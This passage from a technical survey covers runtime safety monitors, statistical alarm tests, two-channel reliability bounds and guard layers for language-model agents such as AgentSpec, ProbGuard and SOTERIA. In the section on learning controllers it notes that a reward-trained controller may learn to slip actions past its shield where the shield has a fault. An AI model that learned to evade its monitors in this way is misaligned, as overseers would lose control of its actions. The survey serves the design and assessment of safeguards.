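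Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before an action takes effect whether the system would stay safe even if it departed from the model by a stated amount. If the engineer allows for an inflow of up to 2.5 litres a second, a monitor that predicts three seconds ahead lets the valve open only below 92.5 litres. This monitor would also fail if the inflow were 5 litres a second. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model.

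In the tank simulation, the controller ran every two seconds. A small unmodelled inflow began after 12 seconds, and the monitor detected it at the next reading, at 14 seconds. The backup then kept the tank safe because the disturbance was small. A monitor that checked only the controller's choices would have missed the inflow. The tests take little computation to run. The controller tests for the tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system each needed between 12 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations. The program derived each test in less than 25 seconds.

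### Combining several uncertain assumptions

ModelPlex gives a yes-or-no answer about measured values, but some assumptions concern things that no sensor measures directly, such as a vehicle's exact starting position. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each such assumption holds. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption and use past data to adjust its output, so that assumptions given a probability of 0.8 hold about 80 per cent of the time. Finally, they combine the outputs into one level of confidence that the proof applies.

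Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and the monitors estimate that they hold with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.72. Dependence makes little difference here, because the true probability must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. It matters more if the proof needs at least one of two sensors to work. If each sensor works with probability 0.9, independence gives 0.99, but if the sensors only fail together, in a shared power failure, the probability is 0.9.

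Since the assumptions together imply safety, the combined confidence cannot overstate the probability of safety by more than it overstates the probability that the assumptions hold. But it can understate the probability of safety by a lot. For example, a tank at 20 litres is in no danger from an inflow of 2.5 litres a second, even though the proof no longer applies. To limit errors in both directions, Ruchkin and colleagues have to assume that the system is rarely safe when the assumptions fail.

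They tested the method on a simulated car that must climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual share of safe runs was 0.13 with multiplication, compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the two monitors alone. For the underwater vehicle, it was 0.107, hardly better than the 0.111 of the better single monitor. In the worst confidence range of each study, multiplication still overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on average.

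### Betting against a hypothesis

A single reading can refute the tank's flow model, but not a statistical assumption. For example, prediction regions with 90 per cent coverage should miss the true level 10 per cent of the time. A monitor must therefore test whether there have been too many misses, and it repeats the test after every prediction. E-processes, which let statistical model checking stop sampling at any time, also suit this repeated testing.

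An e-process is easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair, or worse, if it were true. Take the hypothesis that each region misses with a probability of at most 10 per cent, whatever happened before. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 2.8 after a miss and by 0.8 after a hit. If misses have a probability of exactly 10 per cent, the average factor is

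0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Three misses in a row would turn 1 unit into almost 22. Either something unlikely has happened or the hypothesis is false.

Ville's inequality makes this exact. If the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. The average wealth is then at least q × 1/α, but fair or unfavourable bets cannot raise the average above 1, so q is at most α. If the alarm is set at a wealth of 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over a run of any length. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes that Ville worked with binary sequences but that the result holds much more generally.

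*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines e-processes for hypotheses that allow many probability distributions. An e-process is never negative, and its average value at the time of stopping is at most 1 under each of those distributions, for any stopping rule that does not look ahead.

### Testing exchangeability

Exchangeability is such a hypothesis, and it is too broad for ordinary bets to work. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves that for binary data, a betting scheme's wealth can never rise if the scheme is fair or unfavourable under every exchangeable distribution. An e-process avoids this problem by using a separate bet against each distribution and never exceeding the smallest wealth among them. According to *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), the version in the 2021 paper works only for data with a small number of possible values.

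Another solution, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) credits to Vovk, is to show the gambler only the ranks of the errors, not the data. After each prediction, the monitor calculates p, the share of errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, breaking ties at random. If the errors are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of earlier values. The monitor can multiply the gambler's wealth by 0.5/√p, which then averages 1. An error among the largest 1 per cent multiplies the wealth by at least 5, and the smallest error so far roughly halves it. If a level sensor drifts and the errors grow, small values of p become common and the wealth rises.

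### Auditing a learned safety certificate

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply betting to a different assumption. A barrier certificate is a function B that scores every state at least 0 and every unsafe state at least 1. Its score must never rise on average from one step to the next. By the same argument as for the gambler's wealth, a run that starts with a score of 0.02 has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. When a neural network learns B from data, the score may rise on average in some states, or start to do so when conditions change.

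The monitor bets that the score B will rise. After each step, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × (change in B), choosing the stake λ from earlier changes. It needs no system model or calibration data. Cao and colleagues tested it on systems with valid certificates, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states and a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent. With the standard threshold, the alarm rate was at most 0.9 per cent from any starting state. On two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent from about 80 per cent of the starting states.

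Cao and colleagues also monitored a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When alarms automatically locked the arm, it left the workspace in 19, and no run without a fault raised an alarm. To get early alarms, they lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

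An alarm means that the certificate is no longer supported, but it does not predict harm. When Cao and colleagues disturbed one of the simulated systems so that its certificate no longer held, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, although none of them became unsafe.

### Alarms in 135 of 135 runs

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested such a monitor with three pretrained forecasting models on five real datasets, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. An adapter, a small program that learns from recent errors, corrected the incoming forecasts. The monitor tested the adapter's errors for exchangeability by betting on ranks, with a false-alarm limit of 5 per cent. It compared each error with those in a sliding window of the last 250 steps and restarted after each alarm.

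Han and Qu fixed the design and the criteria for success before the runs. They compared three versions. The full version responded to an alarm by making the adapter learn faster and partly resetting its estimate of its own uncertainty. The second did not respond to alarms and only limited the influence of extreme errors. The third used the full set of responses with a simpler learner. With three random seeds for each combination, there were 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 runs on unaltered data.

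| Errors given to the monitor | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| artificial, exchangeable | at most 1 of 60 in each test |
| from the full system on artificial data without drift | 60 of 60 |
| from the real datasets | 135 of 135 |

If the errors had been exchangeable, the expected number of runs with an alarm would have been at most about 7 of 135, by Ville's inequality. Instead, every run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. The first row of the table shows that the betting procedure did not cause the excess alarms. The second shows that the adapter's own learning was enough to make its errors non-exchangeable. Consecutive forecasts also shared 95 of their 96 target values, which made neighbouring errors similar.

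These alarms are consistent with Ville's inequality, which limits alarms only when the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis, that the errors were exchangeable, was probably false. But an alarm could result from either ordinary dependence between neighbouring errors or a change that called for action. The system had no way to tell which from the alarms, and it acted on all of them.

The response then made forecasts much worse on the weather data. During a brief disturbance, repeated alarms kept the response active. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the worst step was about 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two models, errors grew so large that a safeguard ended all six runs of the full version. Han and Qu tested the parts of the response separately and found that resetting the uncertainty estimate was enough to cause the failure, while faster learning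 alone never did. The failure also required immediate feedback. When the correct values arrived 96 steps late, no run failed, but the full version still did worse than the adapter alone.

Limiting the influence of extreme errors helped and needed no statistical guarantee. When Han and Qu corrupted isolated values, a version with a fixed cut-off and no betting resisted the corruption best. All the results come from one configuration, so other responses might do better. Changing the detector would not be enough, since two alternative detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

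A monitor can raise fewer useless alarms by testing the property that matters instead of exchangeability. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) recommends tests that reject only overconfident forecasts and tolerate small deviations. With enough data, a test of perfect calibration will reject any real forecaster. For the tank, the monitor could bet against the hypothesis that at most 12 per cent of regions miss. This allows some slack above the intended 10 per cent and raises no alarm when regions are too wide.

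### How long the evidence takes

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that, with the best bets, the expected time to an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average amount each observation adds to the logarithm of the wealth. The table applies this formula to the tank's prediction regions, assuming that the alarm is raised at a wealth of 20 and that the gambler knows the new miss rate.

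| True miss rate | Predictions until an alarm, testing for more than 10 per cent | Testing for more than 12 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | about 20 | about 25 |
| 15 per cent | about 245 | about 750 |

With one prediction a day, as in the earlier calibration example, the monitor would take eight months to detect a 50% increase in the miss rate, and longer if it had to estimate the new rate along the way. More frequent predictions give more data, but their errors are correlated, and the bets have to account for that.

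Repeated restarts make the delay worse. Cao and colleagues point out that their false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. A monitor restarted daily with a limit of 5 per cent could raise about 18 false alarms a year. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 per cent would require raising the daily threshold from 20 to 7,300, so an alarm would need about three times as much evidence. In some of the robot-arm runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it.

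### Assumptions that leave no trace

Some false assumptions produce no evidence before harm occurs. In the earlier example of rare mains surges, the readings look normal until the first surge. Valentin notes that no finite sample can test whether a forecaster is calibrated in every exact situation. A rare and dangerous situation may therefore first occur when the system already relies on the forecast.

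In other cases the evidence exists but the sensors do not detect it. The stuck level sensor from the earlier examples passes the tank's test indefinitely. Adding a flow meter to the inlet could reveal the fault. If the meter shows an inflow of 1.5 litres a second and the level reading does not change, the outflow would also have to be 1.5 litres a second for the reading to be correct, which is more than the model's limit of 1. The meter would not help if the inflow were exactly 1 litre a second, or if the same electrical fault stopped both instruments.

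### What the monitors assume

Each monitor adds assumptions. ModelPlex needs readings that arrive on time and sensor errors within a stated bound, and it cannot detect what happens between readings. Ruchkin and colleagues use past data to adjust their monitors, so a distribution shift can make the confidence levels wrong. The monitor for barrier certificates needs the system's state to calculate B. A monitor's code can also be faulty. Platzer notes that the ModelPlex tests use exact real numbers, which computers have to round. He also describes a tool, VeriPhy, that generates machine code with a chain of proofs from the model to the processor.

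An engineer can monitor some of these assumptions, but each new monitor relies on assumptions of its own, so some will always be left unmonitored. Adding a monitor can still be worthwhile if its assumptions are easier to test than the one it checks. For example, an engineer can test on a workbench whether a level sensor is accurate to half a litre, but no such test can establish that the inflow will never exceed 2 litres a second.

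### Acting on an alarm

The backup needs its own justification. In ModelPlex, that justification comes from the verified model, so when the test shows that the model is wrong, the proof of the backup no longer applies either. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe recovery only if the deviation stays within the bound the prediction monitor allowed for. Beyond that bound, the backup is only a best effort. Han and Qu conclude that the betting methods they reviewed do not provide a response that limits the losses from a false alarm.

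The right response also depends on which assumption has failed. Locking the brakes is reasonable for most faults in a robot arm, though it rarely completes the task. Of the 180 faulty runs, 10 succeeded with the protective stop and 12 without it. For the tank, closing the valve is right if the inflow is too strong but wrong if a pipe has burst. If 4 litres a second are running out, the test fails within a second, but the valve can add at most 2 litres a second, so no valve setting can stop a tank at 50 litres from emptying within 25 seconds. Someone could still limit the damage by switching off the heater, but the controller's model does not include that action.

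## How do a tested system and a proved monitor add up to one failure probability?

Engineers often have only test results for a complex controller, but they can support a simple monitor or backup with a proof. A regulator who must approve the two together needs a single failure probability. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives an upper bound on it. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s.

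Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code had no faults, so the system was required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per demand, where a demand is any occasion when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, uses no software and does much less. It is so simple that its designers might claim it has no design faults, though a regulator would be unlikely to accept that as certain.

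### Why fallible programs fail together

Suppose both systems were ordinary programs that each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If they failed independently, they would fail together on 1 demand in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, refuted the independence assumption for the programs described earlier.

The usual explanation for shared failures is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, and that any team's program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000 on average. But both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is 100 times the figure for independent failures. In general,

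P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that programs developed for A and B fail on a given demand. The covariance measures how far the two programs find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Rushby note that assessors rarely know it and cannot easily estimate it. A second program is still useful, since 1 in 10,000 is better than 1 in 1,000, but nobody can tell in advance how useful.

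Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from the assessor's probability that the two channels are no worse than independent, meaning that they fail together no more often than independent channels would. Any remaining doubt raises the failure probability the assessor must allow for. If each channel is known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000 and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that they are no worse than independent, the system's failure probability could be as high as 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000.

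The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing whether such versions fail independently and applies it to 224 problems, with twelve models and five programming languages.

### A channel that may be perfect

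Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether the simple channel is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, however long it operates. Perfection differs from correctness, which is relative to a specification.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. If both values are known, then

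```
P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
                = p_A × p_B
```

The first line holds because the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. B might still handle the demand in that case, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

The second line requires independence, which is justified here because whether B is imperfect is a property of its whole design, fixed before the demand arises. Learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will mishandle the next demand. Learning that B has *failed* on this demand would raise that probability for A, because the failure suggests that the demand is hard.

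*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) describes the same argument with two urns. In the first, each ball is a possible demand, and it is black if A mishandles that demand. In the second, each ball is a program that B's developers might have produced, and it is black if that program falls short of the required standard. Drawing a demand from the first urn does not affect which program was drawn from the second.

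The property has to be that B is perfect. If it were only that B has a valid proof, a wrong specification could make the first line of the derivation false.

### What the assessor doesn't know

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known, but in practice an assessor has to judge them. Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. The next toss of a coin is uncertain even to someone who knows the exact probability of heads. The second kind includes uncertainty about whether the coin is fair, which more tosses reduce.

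The probability p_A is the long-run share of demands on which channel A fails. For channel B, Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have developed for the same problem, with the same amount of checking. Then p_B is the share of those programs that are imperfect.

An assessor's beliefs about the two values can be linked even though the events are independent once the values are known. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less as well. Suppose the assessor thinks two cases equally likely:

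| | p_A | p_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers understood the problem well | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| They understood it badly | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00001, which is too low by almost half.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the shared doubts into a third number, C. With probability C, something common to both channels is wrong, such as a safety requirement or a shared mechanism, and they assume that the system is then certain to fail. Otherwise, they treat the assessor's beliefs about the two channels as independent, so the averages multiply:

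P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P\*(A) × P\*(B) ≤ C + P(A) × P(B).

P\*(A) and P\*(B) are the assessor's average values for p_A and p_B if there is no common fault. P(A) and P(B) are the overall averages, which are slightly higher.

This step depends on C accounting for every link between the two beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby argue that hard demands create no further link, because a machine-checked proof applies equally to hard and easy demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues are less confident, because a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which would also make it less likely that B's developers got everything right.

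### Claim limits and worked numbers

British assessors commonly reject any claim that a system's failure probability is below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Such a claim limit reflects doubts that no amount of evidence about the particular system will remove. The recommended limit in British civil nuclear power is 1 in 100,000 for faults common to several channels. Littlewood and Rushby think a much smaller C, such as 1 in 10 million, could be plausible for common faults alone. They set C to 1 in 100,000 so that it also covers any other link between the assessor's beliefs.

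| P(A) | P(B) | C | Bound on system failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000101 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000101 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000002 |

The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example. The second appears in Rushby's slides and the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. With modest claims for each channel, the first row gives a bound 50 times lower than A's failure probability alone.

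Improving the proof a hundredfold, from the first row to the third, only about halves the bound. At that point C accounts for 99 per cent of the bound, and further work on the proof barely lowers it unless someone also reduces the doubts about the shared specification. Littlewood and Rushby accept that this may be reason to distrust claims of extremely high reliability in general. It may also mean that their method is too crude for such claims, because C mixes real common faults with links that exist only in the assessor's mind.

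Littlewood and Povyakalo showed how to do without C, using an approach that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is too, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. The remaining 15 per cent doubt limits what the assessor can claim about the average failure probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor with 95 per cent confidence in strict limits for both channels, and no further information, cannot claim an average below about 0.05. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 0.001 and p_B at most 0.1, the bound falls to about 0.000005. Most of the improvement therefore comes from limiting how high p_A and p_B could be if the main claims are wrong.

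### Where P(B) comes from

P(A) can come from random testing, which is practical down to about 1 in 10,000 if the runs meet the conditions for statistical model checking. P(B) is harder to justify. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, lists what could be wrong with a formally verified program and suggests probabilities that an assessor might reach after careful checks:

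| What could be wrong | Suggested probability |
|---|---|
| The formal statements do not mean what their authors intended | 0.0001 |
| The proof leaves something out, such as the step from the verified design to the running code | 0.0001 |
| The proof checker accepts a false proof | 0.00001 |

The list leaves out wrong requirements because they belong in C. The fault that fuzzing found in Lean's runtime would belong in the second row. To reduce the first risk, Rushby recommends trying to prove statements that should follow from the specification and, where possible, running the specification on examples.

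The figures add up to about 0.0002, but they are one expert's judgement. Littlewood and Rushby say that nobody has experience of assigning such probabilities, which is why they used the much more cautious 0.01. Counting perfect programs would not help, because by the 3/p rule for failure-free runs, confirming a figure of 0.0001 would take about 30,000 comparable verified programs, all known to be perfect.

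Even a long record of safe operation leaves the question open. In his slides, Rushby gives two possible explanations for the good record of airliner software, and he does not know which is true. The certification process may make imperfect software rarer than 1 in a billion. Or it may achieve only 1 in 10,000, with the manufacturers' extensive testing ensuring that imperfect software seldom fails.

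Even a rough value of P(B) can still reduce the testing needed. A single program's failure probability is the probability that it is imperfect times the probability that it fails if imperfect. Rushby notes that nuclear assessors traditionally treat the first probability as 1 and test until they can claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If they accepted even a 90 per cent chance that the program is perfect, they could make the same claim after testing to 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 failure-free runs instead of 30,000.

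### Learning from tests of the simple channel

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues report that in the worst case P(B) does not fall, even after B passes infinitely many tests. A program that fails once in a trillion demands passes practically the same tests as a perfect one, so we cannot distinguish the two by their successes.

They therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, a failure probability of at most some tiny ε. For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure in its lifetime. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, then

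P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, meaning it fails on at most a fraction ε of demands. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to Littlewood and Rushby's.

Tests now count as evidence, but it takes a great many to lower the upper limit on p_B much. In one example with ε at 1 in a million, the limit is 0.78 after one successful test, 0.74 after 100,000 and 0.00014 after 10 million. But 10 million successful tests would be enough on their own to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that B fails on fewer than 1 demand in 3 million, so the model adds little by then. With a realistic number of tests, most of the confidence in B still has to come from its simplicity and its proof.

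Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, raises a different objection. Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Taken literally, this means that B must be perfect if it handles even one demand on which A fails. In Popov's example, an assessor starts with a 50 per cent belief that B is perfect, then sees A fail once and B not at all in 5,000 tests. Under the assumption, the assessor must conclude with certainty that the system will never fail. Popov also proves that beliefs about the two channels that start out independent can become dependent even after tests with no failures.

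The formula p_A × p_B is still a valid bound, because the assumption only has to be at least as bad as reality. The mistake is to treat the assumption as a description of how B behaves and use it to interpret test results. An assessor can avoid the absurd conclusion by judging A from its tests and B from its proof, then applying the bound at the end. If B fails a test, Littlewood and Rushby say that it can no longer be claimed to be perfect and engineers must replace it.

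Popov's warning also applies to assessors who record only whether the whole system failed. If B fails a test but A prevents a system failure, they record a success and become more confident, even though B's failure has just refuted the argument for B.

### Monitors that act when they shouldn't

A backup that can shut down a reactor can also do so needlessly. For an aircraft monitor, Littlewood and Rushby bound the rates of the two kinds of error separately:

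```
missed failures   ≤ M₁ + F(A) × P(B₁)
needless alarms   ≤ M₂ + F(B₂) × P(B₂)
```

F(A) is the rate at which the main system violates a safety requirement, and P(B₁) is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting these violations. P(B₂) is the probability that the monitor is capable of a needless alarm, and F(B₂) is how often it would raise one if it is. M₁ and M₂ cover mechanisms that the main system and the monitor share, such as sensors.

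Needless shutdowns can easily outnumber missed ones. Suppose a reactor has two demands a year and the probability of a missed shutdown is at most 0.00002 per demand, which gives at most 0.00004 missed shutdowns a year. If the backup has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that would shut the reactor down needlessly once a year, it adds 0.01 needless shutdowns a year on average, or 250 times that bound. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a P(B₁) of 0.001 is already very useful, but that P(B₂) may have to be as low as 1 in a million if false alarms are dangerous and testing has not shown them to be rare.

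An incident in February 2005 shows that the choice of what to monitor can matter more than the monitor's quality. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

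In May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, and it triggered a reset when the aircraft really did roll that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof of its code would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby add that the match between a monitored property and the real danger varies from case to case, so it needs its own reliability estimate and cannot be part of P(B).

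They recommend taking monitored properties directly from the system's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe, and generating the monitor with runtime verification tools. They hope the monitor and the main system will share fewer mistakes because engineers build the main system from much more detailed requirements, and they drop C from these formulas. The A300 incident suggests that doubt about the monitored property should stay in the sum.

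### When the complex channel learns

The bound doesn't depend on how channel A works, so A can be a neural network. Suppose the tank's learned controller would cause an overflow on 1 day in 1,000 without its shield, and the shield has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. If the level sensor that both rely on causes an overflow on 1 day in 10,000, the bound is 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00011 per day. The sensor accounts for about 90 per cent of this, so a better shield would lower the bound only slightly.

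Engineers have to measure A's failure rate without the shield's corrections, for example by using a simulator to count how often its own choices would cause an overflow. The rate may be high if the controller was trained behind a post-shield.

Learning can also undermine the independence that the derivation relies on. If A trains with B in place and earns more reward by getting an action past it, A may learn to fail where B has a fault. A is then more likely to fail if B is imperfect, so the product of the two probabilities is no longer an upper bound. This risk did not arise with the Sizewell software, because it was not trained by reward.

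Popov describes one application of conservative assessment to autonomous vehicles, a calculation of how many miles a vehicle must drive before an assessor can be confident that it is safe enough. The calculation treats the vehicle as a single black box, so it would not count the proof of a monitor inside the vehicle as separate evidence.

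## What do these guarantees amount to for agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model reads a request, calls a tool such as "send email" or "cancel reservation", reads the result and chooses its next call. A monitor can sit between the agent and its tools, just as a shield sits between the tank's controller and its valve. But three things that the tank example took for granted are missing:

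- **A short list of actions.** The tank's valve is open or closed, but an email can contain any text.
- **Rules that a program can check.** Deciding whether an email contains private information takes a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes.
- **A trusted environment model.** The result of a tool call depends on databases, websites and people. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, point out that the environments of these agents do not supply the knowledge of risks that a shield needs.

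Designers have tried writing rules by hand, learning a model from past runs, verifying the agent's plan, and verifying the software around the agent.

### Rules written by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for safety rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. One of their examples concerns money transfers:

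```
trigger   Transfer
check     !is_to_family_member
enforce   user_inspection
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent must ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the language model reconsider. Someone has to write the condition `is_to_family_member` as an ordinary program. Checking the conditions takes less than 3 milliseconds on average.

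The evidence for AgentSpec is experimental, as it comes with no theorem. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the risky code. That leaves 31 possible misses out of 364 programs, or about 9 per cent. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

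Wang and colleagues had written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The results therefore show that the rule language can express such rules, but not that the rules would catch a danger nobody had described. They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code and 71 per cent of the hazards in a simulated household. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop a robot from watering plants. Another did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

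### A Markov chain learned from traces

A rule that checks only the next action may act too late. Suppose a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each errand may be harmless by itself, but the risk grows as the agent accepts more. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability that the rest of a run will be safe.

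An expert first chooses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. A program counts how often each state follows another in recorded traces. In one example, 31 of the 184 steps from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, a probability of about 17 per cent. The result is a Markov chain, which resembles a Markov decision process except that the agent's choices are already part of the probabilities. The monitor calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

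The theorem behind ProbGuard says that with enough traces,

P(|estimated probability of safety − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for an error ε of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence. Their experiments used 30 traces per task, so the theorem does not cover the monitors they tested. An error of 0.1 would also be too large for a strict risk limit.

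The theorem also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, but a state consisting of a few facts about the kitchen leaves out most of what influences a language model, such as the instructions it has read so far. The traces also come from an agent without a monitor, so if warnings change how the agent behaves, the probabilities no longer describe it.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested the monitor on self-driving software that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned before every violation in seven scenarios. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

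*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning and continually updating a Markov decision process while the agent works. The program is a proof of concept for an agent that repairs software, and developers must still define the states by hand.

### Plans that a verifier checks first

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026), the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program with branches for different results. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every call respects its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

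One airline policy allows a cancellation only if no flight in the reservation has taken place. Expressed as a formula, every call to the cancellation tool must come after a call to the flight-status tool with the same reservation number and the answer "not flown". In He and colleagues' example, a plan looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The verifier rejects the plan for not checking the flight status, and the language model has to repair it.

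Some plans still fail verification after eight retries, and an agent may depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each call against the same formulas. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for the steps that remain open. The plan also helps with requirements about the future, such as reading a file back after writing it. A gate cannot make the agent do this because it decides on one action at a time, but the verifier can require it on every path that completes the task, with the end of the task as the deadline.

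He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models and found no violations. Without any safeguard, 42 to 90 per cent of runs had no violations, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 47 to 93 per cent with AgentSpec rules.

The monitor is mainly responsible for the perfect score. With verified plans but no monitor, only 80 per cent of airline runs by GPT-5.4 mini and 58 per cent of those by Gemini 3 Flash were free of violations. An unverified plan raised the share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed without a violation from 34 to 44 per cent, and verifying the plan added only two points. Reusable sub-plans and the monitor brought the share to 60 per cent.

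The score of 100 per cent is measured against 24 to 41 formulas per benchmark. A language model drafted the formulas, and He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark correcting them by hand. They also corrected some and added others while auditing the results. A monitor that enforces a set of formulas should score 100 per cent against that same set, so the result shows that the software works, not that the formulas capture the airline's policy. The contracts also have to match the real tools. The monitor stops the run if a result breaks the tool's contract, but it could not detect that a flight-status tool had returned an outdated "not flown".

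### A verified boundary around the agent

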